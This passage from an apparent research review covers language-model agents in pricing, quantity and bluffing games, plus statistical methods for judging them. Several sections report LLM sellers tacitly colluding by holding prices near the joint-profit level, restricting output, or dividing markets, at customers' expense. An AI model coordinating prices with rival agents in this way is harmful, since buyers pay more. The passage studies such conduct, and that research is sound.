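The effect of hiding the rival's price is the less certain of the two. The five runs behind the 0.56 ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, and the highest was within the range of the unchanged design. With the summary alone, all five runs were below that range. Bichler and colleagues also tested the unchanged design in the market where the cheapest seller gets all the sales, and its index was 0.88 on that market's own scale.

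### Profits against learning algorithms

A shop that uses a language model may compete with one that uses a conventional pricing program. Bichler and colleagues tested the summary seller, updating every 25 periods, against each of four standard learning algorithms, which try many prices and gradually use the most profitable ones more often. Over 2,000 periods, the summary seller earned 71 to 72 per cent of the two sellers' total profit, averaged over ten runs against each algorithm.

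It did so mostly by undercutting. In the last tenth of the periods, it charged less than the algorithm 57 to 60 per cent of the time. The algorithms were still far from finished learning, since markets containing only these algorithms took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle near cost. The profit share therefore measures how quickly the model adapts, and is weak evidence of how it would do against an opponent that had finished learning.

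The raw-history seller faced a wider set of opponents, but played only one run against each. The table gives profit as a percentage of what a single seller could earn by charging everyone 0.36.

| Opponent | Periods | Model's share of total profit (%) | Model's own profit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 300 | 62.7 | 20 |
| PPO | 230 | 66.1 | 25 |
| Coin betting | 300 | 28.9 | 16 |
| Full-information regret matching | 300 | 75.1 | 12 |
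| Weighted fictitious play | 100 | 46.4 | 10 |
| Win-up-lose-down | 100 | 50.0 | 45 |
| Undercut-last | 86 | 84.3 | 58 |

Two algorithms, coin betting and weighted fictitious play, beat the model. Both learn from full-information feedback, so they adapt much faster than Exp3, which gets only payoff feedback. Coin betting priced one or two steps below the model's high prices for about 200 periods. The model then abandoned its high price, and both sellers ended at about 0.19. Weighted fictitious play, which predicts the rival's next price from recent ones and picks the best response to it, held the model to about 35 per cent of the profit in the last 40 periods.

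Profit shares can also mislead. The model took three-quarters of the profit against regret matching, but both sellers charged close to cost for most of that run. The model earned more against coin betting, even though it lost.

### One seller holds the price and the other undercuts

Bichler and colleagues also matched a raw-history seller with a summary seller that could see its rival's prices and updated its probabilities in every period. Prices were low and erratic for about 45 periods, then both sellers raised them to the top of the range. In the last 100 periods, the raw-history seller charged 0.36 every time. The summary seller matched it in two-thirds of the periods and charged one step less in the rest.

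| Periods | Raw-history seller's price | Summary seller's price | Raw-history seller's profit | Summary seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 0.360 | 0.360 | 130 | 130 |
| One-third | 0.360 | 0.347 | 0 | 247 |
| Average | 0.360 | 0.356 | 87 | 169 |

The summary seller earns almost twice as much as the other seller because it takes all the customers in every third period. The average market price of 0.356 and the index of 0.98 don't show this difference. On their own, they would suggest that the two sellers share the market at the highest possible price.

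In another run, the summary seller could not see its rival's prices. It priced below the raw-history seller in about three-quarters of the last 100 periods and took 71 per cent of the profit. The raw-history seller occasionally undercut it to win back customers, then returned to a high price, a pattern Bichler and colleagues call anchor-and-harvest. The market price averaged 0.26, as it did in a run with three raw-history sellers, where the price repeatedly fell towards cost and jumped back up. A constant price of 0.26 would have produced the same average.

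The average price is enough to measure the harm to customers in this market, because they buy the same number of units at any price up to 0.36. Researchers need the whole price path and each seller's profit to judge the sellers' strategies.

Each of the twelve setups in this set, which used mixed designs, more than two sellers or a second model, was run only once, for 300 periods. With three raw-history sellers, prices kept collapsing and recovering, while with four they stayed at 0.36 from period 74 on. A second run of either market might have gone differently, so these results do not establish that a fourth seller makes high prices more stable. The same caution applies to two runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The two sellers split the profit equally when the model did not reason before answering, but one of them took 96 per cent when it did. The sampling settings also differed between these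 runs, because the researchers could not set the temperature when reasoning was switched on.

### Regret when the rival reacts

Bichler and colleagues also report each seller's regret, measured as learning theorists do against the best single price:

$$\max_p\sum_t\pi(p,r_t)-\sum_t\pi(p_t,r_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the seller's price in period $t$, $r_t$ the rival's price, and $\pi$ the seller's profit. As they point out, this leaves out how the rival would have reacted to other prices.

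The omission can hide a very poor strategy. Suppose a seller always charges 0.113 against a rival that follows the win-up-lose-down rule from the table above, raising its price by one step after a sale and lowering it by one step after a period without one. The rival starts at 0.126, so in the first period the seller takes all the customers and earns 13. The rival then drops to 0.113, the two tie, and the seller earns 6.5. Because the rival made a sale, it goes back up to 0.126, and the cycle repeats. The seller's price is a best response in every period, so its regret is zero. Over 100 periods it earns 975.

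Now suppose the seller always charges 0.36. It sells nothing for 18 periods while the rule's price rises one step at a time. From period 19 on, both charge 0.36 and the seller earns 130 per period, for a total of 10,660. The regret formula assigns this price zero profit, because at 0.36 the seller would have sold nothing against the low prices that the rule charged on the observed path.

A fairer measure replaces $r_t$ in the first sum with $r_t(p)$, the price the rival would have charged in period $t$ if the seller had always charged $p$. Learning theorists call this policy regret. It is easy to calculate when the rival is a programmed rule, but requires new runs when the rival is another language model.

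The raw-history seller did well in the actual match with this rule. From period 3 on, it charged the same price as the rule, and both reached 0.36 in period 21. It cannot have been copying the rule's last price, because that would have left it one step behind during the climb. It must have predicted each increase, although it could have done so just by extending the trend one step.

### Competition in quantities

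In Cournot competition, sellers decide how much to produce, and the total quantity sets a single price for everyone. Suppose the price is 13 minus the total and each unit costs 1. In equilibrium, two sellers produce 4 units each, the price is 5 and each earns 16. If both produce only 3 units, the price rises to 7 and each earns 18. But if one seller produces 3, the other earns the most, 20.25, by producing 4.5. Holding back output is like keeping the price high in Bertrand competition.

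Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, had GPT-4 choose both its output and an investment that lowers its costs. The paper dates from January 2026, but GPT-4 is from 2023 and has long been superseded. GPT-4 settled at the equilibrium in all three runs against a rival that always produced the equilibrium quantity, and in all three runs against a program that played the best response to the previous period's output.

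With two copies of GPT-4, output fell to as little as half the equilibrium level. In nine runs of 300 periods, average prices ranged from 10 per cent to more than 80 per cent above equilibrium, and some prices were more than double the equilibrium price. (The abstract gives the peak as 200 per cent above equilibrium, which would be triple that price, but the results give it as 200 per cent of the equilibrium price.) In markets with five sellers of different sizes, prices averaged 12 to 32 per cent above equilibrium. The four larger sellers held back output, while the smallest produced more than its equilibrium quantity and profited from the high price. This pattern appeared in only three runs, although Deshpande and Jacobson found similar results in a market with six sellers.

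Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the models were restricting output deliberately. They point out that the models' investments were close to optimal, and that the market would have returned to equilibrium within a few periods if both sellers had switched to best responses. Neither point is strong evidence. Investing the maximum was the best choice in almost every situation, so a model could choose it without reasoning about its rival. And a best-response program would find the equilibrium, but that does not mean GPT-4 could have found it in the same position.

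GPT-4's success against the other two opponents is better evidence, but those opponents were easier to learn from. If the rival's output is constant, any change in profit comes from the seller's own decisions. But two sellers who are both experimenting may happen to cut output at the same time, see their profits rise and conclude that producing less is more profitable. High prices could then result even if neither seller expects retaliation.

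Sellers that each offer several goods can also limit competition by dividing the market between them, as the models did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), an earlier Cournot experiment.

### Foresight, imitation or inertia

Foresight, imitation and inertia can all produce the same flat path of high prices. A seller with foresight keeps its price high because it expects its rival to retaliate against a cut. An imitator keeps its price high because its rival does, and a seller with inertia keeps its price high because it has stopped looking for a better one.

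There is plenty of evidence for inertia. In Bichler and colleagues' comparison, sellers in the unchanged design repeated their previous price in 92 per cent of their last 50 decisions. The raw-history seller that charged 0.36 for 100 periods never retaliated, although its rival undercut it in about a third of those periods. But inertia alone does not explain why sellers stop near the joint-profit price rather than at some other price.

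Imitation could explain that. If two sellers always charge the same price, each one's profit rises as they approach the price that maximizes their joint profit, and falls beyond it. A seller that copies its rival and moves towards the prices that have earned it the most will end up there without considering retaliation. Imitation also fits the effect of hiding the rival's price, since a seller cannot copy a price it does not see.

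The models' notes seem to be evidence of foresight, but weaker evidence than Fish and colleagues' experiment, in which inserted sentences changed the price. Bichler and colleagues searched the notes for phrases about the rival, such as its likely reaction or a price war. They found at least one in 94 per cent of the notes by the raw-history seller and 34 per cent of those by the summary seller that updated every 25 periods. However, a seller that sees its rival's prices has more reason to write about the rival, whatever determines its own price.

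Fish and colleagues also estimated how sellers respond to each other. With the first wording, a seller cut its price by about 0.10 for every 1.00 its rival had cut in the previous period, and 48 per cent of that change carried over to the next period. They interpret this as a scheme of rewards and punishments, but it would be a very mild one. A seller that drops its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for one period and then returns would gain about 7.4 at once and, by these estimates, lose only about 2.6 afterwards. A large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction than the ordinary price changes used to make the estimates.

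In another check, the model was told that earlier profits are preferable to later ones. A seller that avoids undercutting for fear of retaliation should then be more tempted to do it. The average price in 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as the 1.689 without this instruction. But the model was not told how strongly to prefer earlier profits, and a seller with a mild preference would have had no reason to change its price.

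A deviation test would distinguish the three explanations more directly. The researcher rewinds a run to a period with stable high prices, forces one seller to change its price for one period, and then returns it to its old price, while the other seller remains free to choose. Because the model's answers are partly random, the researcher also needs to repeat the run from the same point without forcing a price change. In the market with slightly different products, the three explanations predict different reactions.

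| | Other seller's reaction to a cut to 1.66 | Other seller's reaction to a rise above 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Keeps its price | Keeps its price |
| Imitation | Copies the cut one period later, then returns | Copies the rise one period later, then returns |
| Foresight | Cuts its price until the deviation has cost more than it gained, then returns | Has no reason to follow |

The upward change matters because imitation and foresight can produce the same response to a cut. Copying the rival's last price is a form of tit-for-tat, and it punishes a cut effectively. If a seller cuts its price to 1.66 and returns to 1.925 just as its rival copies the cut, its profit drops by almost 14 in that period, about twice what it gained by cutting. A seller that also copies an increase to 2.10 follows its rival past the price at which both would earn the most.

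Bichler and colleagues leave a test of this kind to future work, so they do not call their price patterns equilibria. Luo and colleagues ran a related test. For each pricing policy, they calculated the rival's best response and checked whether that response kept prices high or exploited the policy by undercutting it. Some policies were robust and others were easy to exploit. Among pairs of policies trained in advance, they found no credible threats, meaning punishments that are in the punisher's own interest to carry out.

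The calculation works because each policy depends only on the two sellers' most recent prices. With four possible prices, there are just 16 situations. A raw-history seller that reads 100 periods and its own notes can face far too many situations to list, so a practical substitute is to force deviations starting from a sample of recorded situations.

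## How many runs a comparison needs

How many times researchers need to repeat a test of a language model, such as a forced price cut, depends on the size of the difference they want to detect and on how much new information each observation adds. A ten-round game usually adds much less than ten separate games.

### Choosing by chance

In some games, such as matching pennies, a good player has to be unpredictable. Two players each pick one of two actions. Row wants the picks to match, and Column wants them to differ. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) used a version in which one of Row's prizes varies. The table gives the payoffs in multiples of a base prize, with Row's first.

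| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

No single cell is an equilibrium, because in each one a player would gain by switching. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, each with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between the two actions. If Column plays Left with probability $q$, Row expects $kq+(1-q)$ from Top and $q+2(1-q)$ from Bottom, and these are equal when $q=1/k$. The same calculation for Column shows that Row should play Top half the time, whatever $k$ is. Raising Row's prize should therefore change Column's play but not Row's.

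One answer can't distinguish a model that always plays Top from one that uses an evenly mixed strategy, and even five may not, because the even mixer has a 1 in 32 chance of answering Top five times in a row. Foster therefore collected between 360 and 1,440 replies for each prize and role from six models current in late 2026. The three commercial models came from their developers' smaller tiers. When the models reasoned before answering and $k$ was 8, they played Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies. People played Top 96 per cent of the time in a 2001 experiment.

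A large sample can still mislead if it pools different prompts. When $k$ was 2, the reasoning models' overall share of Top was close to the correct 50 per cent. But Gemma 4 picked whichever action came first in the prompt in all 1,440 of its replies as Row, and Foster listed each action first half the time. A researcher must examine repeated answers to one exact wording to detect mixing.

Raising the temperature pushes answers towards an even split even where the equilibrium is uneven, so it does not solve the problem. As Column with $k$ at 8, Gemma 4 should have played Left 12.5 per cent of the time. When it answered without reasoning, it played Left 28.1 per cent of the time at a temperature of 0.25 and 31.7 per cent at 1.5.

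### Fresh draws and sequences

A researcher can collect ten choices by sending the same prompt in ten new conversations, or by asking for ten choices in a row while showing the model its earlier choices. The first method measures how likely the model is to give each answer to that prompt, while the second measures how the model chooses when it can react to what it chose before.

In a second task, Foster told the models what probabilities to use, and the two methods gave very different results. In fresh conversations with unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 with reasoning chose the likelier action in all 3,840 replies. When the models saw their earlier choices and had to mix evenly, five of the six chose each action 45 to 55 per cent of the time, but they did so by switching actions from one choice to the next 80 to 99 per cent of the time. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-choice sequences contained exactly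 five of each action, whereas a fair coin would do that in about 12 of 48. An opponent who noticed the alternation could predict most of the models' choices.

Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, found a similar contrast with random numbers. They asked 11 models for 1,000 draws from each of 15 probability distributions, either in one reply or in 1,000 separate requests. In one reply, the median model passed the statistical test for 7 per cent of the distributions. With separate requests, ten of the 11 models passed none. A model that can see its earlier numbers can correct an imbalance. Separate requests repeat the same bias, so adding more of them measures the bias more precisely but does not reduce it. With 1,000 draws, the tests pick up small deviations, so a failure does not always mean a large error.

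A player who fails to choose at random may not realise that doing so is a good idea, or may be unable to produce random choices. Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, separated these explanations by supplying the randomness. In the game, each player has seven horses of different speeds and races each one once. Choosing at random among the remaining horses is an equilibrium. Before each choice, a program offered the model a randomly drawn horse, which the model could accept or ignore. The five models tested were from early 2025 and have since been superseded. The stronger ones tended to accept the offers when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium and they faced another strong model. Against weaker models, they tried to exploit the opponent's habits instead.

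Yang scored each tournament by how much better the choices fit a model that follows the random offers than one that ignores them. With seven horses left, accepting the offer multiplies the odds in favour of following by 4.6, and refusing it multiplies them by 0.4. In the last round, only one horse remains, so the choice carries no information. A single tournament is therefore weak evidence, and the ten tournaments that each pair played are not independent. Yang ran them consecutively so that the models could adapt, and a model that detects its opponent's habit in the second tournament may win the remaining eight because of it.

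Foster also gave the models a random number generator. In the task with stated probabilities, all six models used it almost every time, and their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. In matching pennies, however, Gemma 4 used it in only 7 per cent of decisions when $k$ was 4 or 8, even though it could carry out a mixed strategy with the generator.

### Why ten rounds are not ten observations

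Suppose a model plays 20 games of ten rounds each, and a researcher wants to know how often it cooperates. That makes 200 choices, but choices from the same game tend to be alike, as in the match where GPT-4 defected nine times in a row. If $\rho$ (rho) is the correlation between two choices from the same game, $m$ the number of choices per game and $n$ the total number of choices, the variance of the average is

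$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single choice. Each choice contributes its own variance plus a share for each of the $m-1$ other choices in its game. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With $\rho$ at 0.5, it is $1+9\times0.5=5.5$, so the 200 choices carry as much information as $200/5.5$, or about 36, independent ones. For a cooperation rate near 50 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 16 percentage points instead of 7.

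Making the games longer adds little information. Twenty games of 100 rounds would contain 2,000 choices but provide only as much information as about 40 independent ones, and adding rounds would never raise that figure above 40. The correlation between rounds often weakens as they get further apart, so long games may provide somewhat more information than the formula implies.

The same problem arises in ordinary tests when several questions refer to one text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test, a design effect of about nine.

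The correlation can also be negative. In Gemma 4's sequences with exactly five of each action, $\rho$ is −1/9 and the design effect is zero. The researcher then knows the model's average almost perfectly, but cannot tell from it that the model alternates between the actions.

### Resampling whole games

The cluster bootstrap allows for these correlations without requiring an estimate of $\rho$. For the 20 games above, it works like this:

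1. Draw 20 games at random from the 20, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every round of each drawn game and calculate the cooperation rate.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Resampling individual rounds instead of whole games would treat the rounds as independent. If the model cooperated throughout in ten games and defected throughout in the other ten, resampling rounds would give a standard error of 3.5 points, while resampling games would give about 11. The larger figure is right because the researcher has seen only 20 independent outcomes. In self-play, both players' choices have to stay together when resampling because they belong to the same game.

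Foster resampled whole ten-choice sequences in this way, and *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* resampled whole games 2,000 times. Outside game theory, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of one question as a group for the same reason. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages because a formula is enough. If all games have the same length, it is enough to calculate one average per game and treat the 20 averages as the data. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities such as the time a bubble takes to peak.

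### Why 150 runs in one test and five in another

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, measured how many runs it takes to tell models apart. Ten open models played one another in five single-round games, with 300 runs per matchup. The share of model pairs with a detectable difference levelled off at about 150 runs, and in some games the differences remained undetectable even after 300. The paper cites earlier work on question-answering tests in which only about five repeats were enough to make the results considerably more stable.

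These figures are not directly comparable. Five repeats of a 500-question test produce 2,500 answers, while 150 runs of a single-round game produce 150 choices per player. Repeats of the same questions also bring diminishing returns. In an example by Miller in which questions vary evenly from very easy to very hard, answering each one $K$ times multiplies the variance of the score by

$$\frac{1+2/K}{3}.$$

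Five repeats cut the variance by 53 per cent, and unlimited repeats could cut it by only 67 per cent, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

Opponents play the same role in games. For two models A and B that each play $K$ runs against $M$ shared opponents, the smallest average difference that a study will detect 80 per cent of the time is

$$\delta(K)=2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K}{M}}.$$

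Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's score varies between runs against the same opponent, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the models varies from opponent to opponent. More runs shrink only the last two terms. Suppose scores range from 0 to 1, $\omega^2$ is 0.01, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are both 0.1, and there are eight opponents, as in the study. The smallest detectable difference is then 0.22 with five runs, 0.105 with 150 and 0.102 with 300. Using 32 opponents instead of eight would halve all three differences.

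For these models and games, further runs against the same opponents stopped helping after roughly 150, but that number is not a general rule.

The number of runs needed also varied by game. Mammadli and colleagues checked how often a smaller sample ranked two models in the same order as the full 300 runs. Reaching 95 per cent agreement took 20 runs in Cournot competition and 200 in Colonel Blotto, where players divide a budget among several battlefields. Nearly all the models split the budget evenly, so they differed little. The 200 is probably too low, because those runs are part of the 300 used to check them.

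### Rounds or runs

Mammadli and colleagues also tested selectors, programs that decide which of the ten models to send into each round. These matches lasted 300 rounds, but to limit the cost there was only one run per matchup. The models saw only the current round, but most of the selectors learned from earlier ones. A bad early result can therefore steer a selector away from a good model for many rounds, and one run is not enough to tell how often that happens. Against fixed opponents, one simple selector had the best balance of score and cost in all five games, and that consistency is better evidence than its 300 rounds in any one match.

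With a fixed budget, more rounds per run means fewer runs. The table shows the effective sample size of 200 choices at a constant correlation of 0.5.

| Games | Rounds per game | Equivalent independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 |
| 40 | 5 | 67 |
| 20 | 10 | 36 |
| 4 | 50 | 8 |
| 1 | 200 | 2 |

Short games allow more runs on the same budget, but some behaviour takes time to appear, like the late bubbles in the mixed forecasting market. Shortening a game also changes the game itself when players know its length. A sensible compromise is to make each run just long enough for the behaviour being studied and spend the rest of the budget on more runs.

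### Detecting a gap of 50 Elo points

Some benchmarks rank models by Elo rating, a system from chess that converts wins and losses into points. A player rated 50 points above another should win with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-50/400}}\approx0.572,$$

which is 0.072 above an even chance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed win rate is likely to stray from the true one. For $n$ independent games, the chance of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for $n$ gives

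$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}=\frac{3.689}{2\times0.072^2}\approx356.$$

This is the number in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*. Without rounding the win rate, it would be 362.

The bound limits false alarms, since two equal models will rarely produce a win rate above 57.2 per cent in 356 games. The study can still miss a real gap. If the true rate is 57.2 per cent, the observed rate will fall below that threshold about half the time. An ordinary significance test is less strict and would detect the gap in about 77 per cent of such studies, or 80 per cent if each had about 380 games.

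Each pair of models in the audit played only 10 to 18 games of each type, so its authors drew no conclusions about 50-point gaps within individual pairs. For each type of game, they combined a model's results against all the others into one rating, but these ratings still had a typical standard error of 40 points. If the errors are independent, the difference between two ratings has a standard error of about 57 points, so a 50-point gap could easily be due to chance.

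Halving the difference a comparison must detect quadruples the number of runs it needs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that a test of AI agents needs about nine runs per agent to detect an improvement of two percentage points, and 36 to detect one point. The agents' scores typically varied by only 1.5 points from run to run, but a single choice between cooperating and defecting varies far more. By the same calculation, detecting a ten-point difference between two cooperation rates near 50 per cent takes about 390 independent choices per model. With the design effect of 5.5 from above, that is about 215 ten-round games per model.

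### Six runs and fifty runs

In the forecasting market, five models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 Mini, formed no bubble in six runs of copies playing together. If a model's true chance of a bubble is $p$, six runs without one have probability $(1-p)^6$. This falls to 5 per cent when

$$p=1-0.05^{1/6}\approx0.39.$$

Six calm runs are compatible with a bubble chance of up to 39 per cent. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take 59 calm runs. The prices also provide some evidence of stability, since a market in which every forecast is exactly 60 is further from a bubble than one in which prices swing. But Qwen3-32B formed bubbles in some runs and stayed calm in others, so a few calm runs are not conclusive.

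Common methods fail badly here. The usual formula for a standard error gives zero when all outcomes are the same, and so does a bootstrap, because every resample of six calm runs contains six calm runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated data and found that both kinds of interval were too narrow in small samples. They recommend Bayesian intervals or Wilson's, which for an observed share $\hat p$ in $n$ runs is

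$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95 per cent.

The market with six different models produced 26 bubbles in 50 runs, and Saxena and colleagues describe the chance of a bubble as roughly 50 per cent. The 95 per cent Wilson interval runs from 39 to 65 per cent. The data rule out a market that nearly always or almost never forms a bubble, but 50 runs of each version would probably not reveal a prompt change that moved the rate from 45 to 60 per cent. The 50 runs contain 15,000 individual forecasts but only 50 observations of whether a bubble forms.

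The human benchmark is even less precise. Five of six human groups formed bubbles, which gives an interval from 44 to 97 per cent. Running the models more times does not narrow that interval.

### What to report

A paper should report the number of runs for every condition, separately from the number of rounds, and say whether its intervals treat choices, games or opponents as the independent observations. Suppose model A cooperates in 62 per cent of its choices and model B in 48 per cent, over 40 ten-round games each. If the correlation between choices within a game is 0.5, the 95 per cent interval for the 14-point gap runs from about −2 to 30 points, which includes zero. Treating the 400 choices per model as independent would give a narrower interval that excludes zero.

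Papers should report the temperature because it affects the model's behaviour as well as the noise. A model that defects in 60 per cent of its answers at a temperature of 1 may defect every time at 0. Miller advises against lowering the temperature merely to get steadier results. A temperature of 0 also doesn't guarantee identical answers. In an example in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a small Qwen model gave a different answer to the same prompt when the server processed eight copies of it together, but not when it processed 32 or 128.

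Seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator, help others repeat a run if the software supports them. Saxena and colleagues set a different seed for every run, agent and period in their open models. OpenAI promised only that a seed would make output mostly repeatable, and Google's interface did not allow repeatable runs. Researchers who use such services should save the complete transcripts. They should also check that their runs do not accidentally share a seed, because that can turn runs meant to be independent into copies.

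Finally, a paper should state whether the models faced paired conditions, meaning the same opponents, starting histories, label orders and random price shocks. Pairing lets the researcher compare the models within each condition before averaging. If two models' scores vary equally across conditions and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their average scores, as doubling the number of runs would. The gain is smaller when most of the variation comes from the models' own random choices, because pairing cannot match those.

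## Lost answers, wording and memorised games

More runs make an estimate more precise, but they cannot correct one that measures the wrong thing. The software may record moves the model never made, the choice may depend on the prompt's wording, or the model may have memorised the game from its training data.

### Empty replies recorded as moves

The best-documented case of false moves comes from *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, by Mateo Pechon-Elkins and Jon Chun. In February 2026 they had seven models play 1,855 games. They later checked their published results against the models' raw replies and withdrew many of the results.

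Each reply was limited to 1,024 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Hidden reasoning counted towards the limit, and Kimi K2 Thinking often used up all its tokens before giving an answer. The program that read the replies did not treat an empty reply as an error. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it recorded a defection instead, which accounted for 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. In a sealed-bid auction, it entered a bid of half the item's value to the bidder, which happens to be the equilibrium bid. This replaced 88.8 per cent of Kimi K2's bids, so the model seemed to bid perfectly even though it had mostly failed to answer.

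The first version of the paper described Kimi K2 as skilled at timing its defections. The table shows how the empty replies changed the cooperation rate of all seven models together, in per cent.

| Rounds | Replies lost | Cooperation among real replies | Cooperation as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 89.7 |
| 3–4 | 9.9 | 95.4 | 85.9 |
| 5–6 | 12.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 |
| 7–8 | 14.5 | 93.0 | 79.5 |
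| 9–10 | 14.9 | 89.4 | 76.1 |
| 11–15 | 15.1 | 89.5 | 76.0 |

The recorded rate is the real rate multiplied by the share of replies that arrived. For the last five rounds, that is 0.895 × 0.849, or 0.76. Most of the decline in the last column comes from a rise in lost replies, though it looks like cooperation slowly breaking down.

A one-round test would have shown much less of the problem. Kimi K2 accounted for all but 19 of the lost replies. It lost at most a third of its replies in the first two rounds and more than nine in ten from round 11 on, probably because it had a longer history to process. In repeated play, each false defection also went into the history that the other player saw. The column for real replies leaves out the false defections but still includes the answers of partners who may have retaliated against them.

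### Effects on other models' ratings

In the prisoner's dilemma, no other model won a rated game against Kimi K2. A player that defects by default will outscore a cooperative partner. In a bluffing game, the fallback move was weak, and models won 82 to 100 per cent of their games against players that mostly did not answer, compared with 35 to 66 per cent against the rest.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun recalculated the ratings without the invalid games, and dropped a model from a game if fewer than half of its moves were valid. The remaining models' ratings rose by 116 to 144 points in the prisoner's dilemma and fell by 43 to 176 in the bluffing game. These shifts overstate how much the invalid games distorted the ratings, because the ratings in each game average 1,500, so removing a very strong or very weak player moves all the others without changing the gaps between them. The order hardly changed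 in the prisoner's dilemma, but some gaps changed in the bluffing game, where Claude Haiku 4.5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash shrank from 190 points to 74.

Changes of that kind undid the paper's main finding. The first version had reported a correlation of −0.95 between ratings in the bluffing game and in a game about predicting a partner's confidence, suggesting that skill at deceiving people came at the expense of understanding them. Only four models had enough valid moves in both games. Their original ratings give a correlation of −0.98, but the recalculated ones give −0.36, with an interval from −0.96 to 0.85. These four had answered almost every prompt in both games, so the distortion came from their opponents. With four models, even a perfect rank correlation would not be significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that their data cannot settle the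 question.

### A false convergence to equilibrium

The bluffing game, Strategic Claim, lasts ten rounds. In each round, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns 3 points. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim that reaches it. If the challenged claim is a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If it is true, the challenger loses 2 and the accused player gains 2.

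In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun calculated, a player with a 1 always bluffs, claiming 5 or 6 with equal probability. A player with a 2 claims 3 or 4, and everyone else is honest. A claim of 6 then comes from a real 6 with probability 1/6 and from a bluffing 1 with probability 1/12, so one in three is a bluff. Challenging it earns, on average,

$$4\cdot\tfrac13-2\cdot\tfrac23=0,$$

which leaves the other player indifferent between challenging and letting it pass. Players with a number of 3 or lower bluff two-thirds of the time, and all players together bluff one-third of the time.

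The first version of the paper used a target bluffing rate of 0.340 for players with low numbers and reported that the models converged to within 4 per cent of it, but it derived this target from payoffs that differed from those in the game. In the raw records, the rate falls from 0.429 in the first two rounds to 0.344 in the last two. But empty replies were replaced with a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff, and they made up 24 per cent of the relevant moves at the start and 33 per cent at the end. Among real replies, the bluffing rate rose from 0.565 to 0.638, fell to 0.483 and ended at 0.515, without moving steadily towards any target.

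In the long record, 25.9 per cent of all moves were claims below the player's own number, which the rules forbade. Nearly all of these were fallbacks. Counting illegal moves would have exposed the fault before anyone fitted a statistical model to the data. The withdrawn results included quantal response estimates for Kimi K2 that described the fallback rule instead of Kimi K2's play.

The simplest precaution is to record a missing answer as missing and to report the share of valid answers by model and round. An average over all rounds would not show that a model gave valid answers early on and then stopped answering.

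### The unannounced last round

The paper's other fault was the comparison with backward induction mentioned earlier, which more runs could not have fixed. Its authors withdrew the comparison because the models were never told that round 15 was the last. The first version had described games of random length, between 7 and 15 rounds, with the maximum known to both players, but the prompt gave only the number of the current round. The models could also exchange messages before each move.

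Under the withdrawn standard, a cooperation rate of about 90 per cent would count as an almost complete failure of reasoning. Pechon-Elkins and Chun now report the rate without a benchmark, because it can be equilibrium play when the players don't know when the game will end.

### One bluffing game in three wordings

Pechon-Elkins and Chun also described Strategic Claim in three ways: as a game with claims and challenges, in formal academic language, and as a bare list of payoffs. For each description, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each played ten games against a copy of themselves. The table shows what percentage of the time players with a number of 3 or lower bluffed.

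| | Original | Formal | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9 | 67.4 | 65.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.8 | 58.9 | 57.7 |

The payoffs were the same under all three wordings. With the original wording, GPT-4o mini looks far too honest to match the equilibrium rate of 66.7 per cent, but with either of the other two it almost matches that rate.

The first version had reported no bluffing in the four reworded conditions because of another silent default. Runs with the reworded prompts did not save the history where the analysis program looked for it, and the program reported a rate of zero when it found no observations.

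The corrected experiment shows that the prompt matters, but not which part of it. Only the original version contains the word "bluff" and a worked example of one. The other two update the permitted range each round, for instance showing 2 to 6 to a player with a 2, which draws attention to the option of claiming a higher number. The original always shows 1 to 6 and states the lower limit in a sentence. Pechon-Elkins and Chun point out both differences and say that separating their effects would take an experiment that varies each independently.

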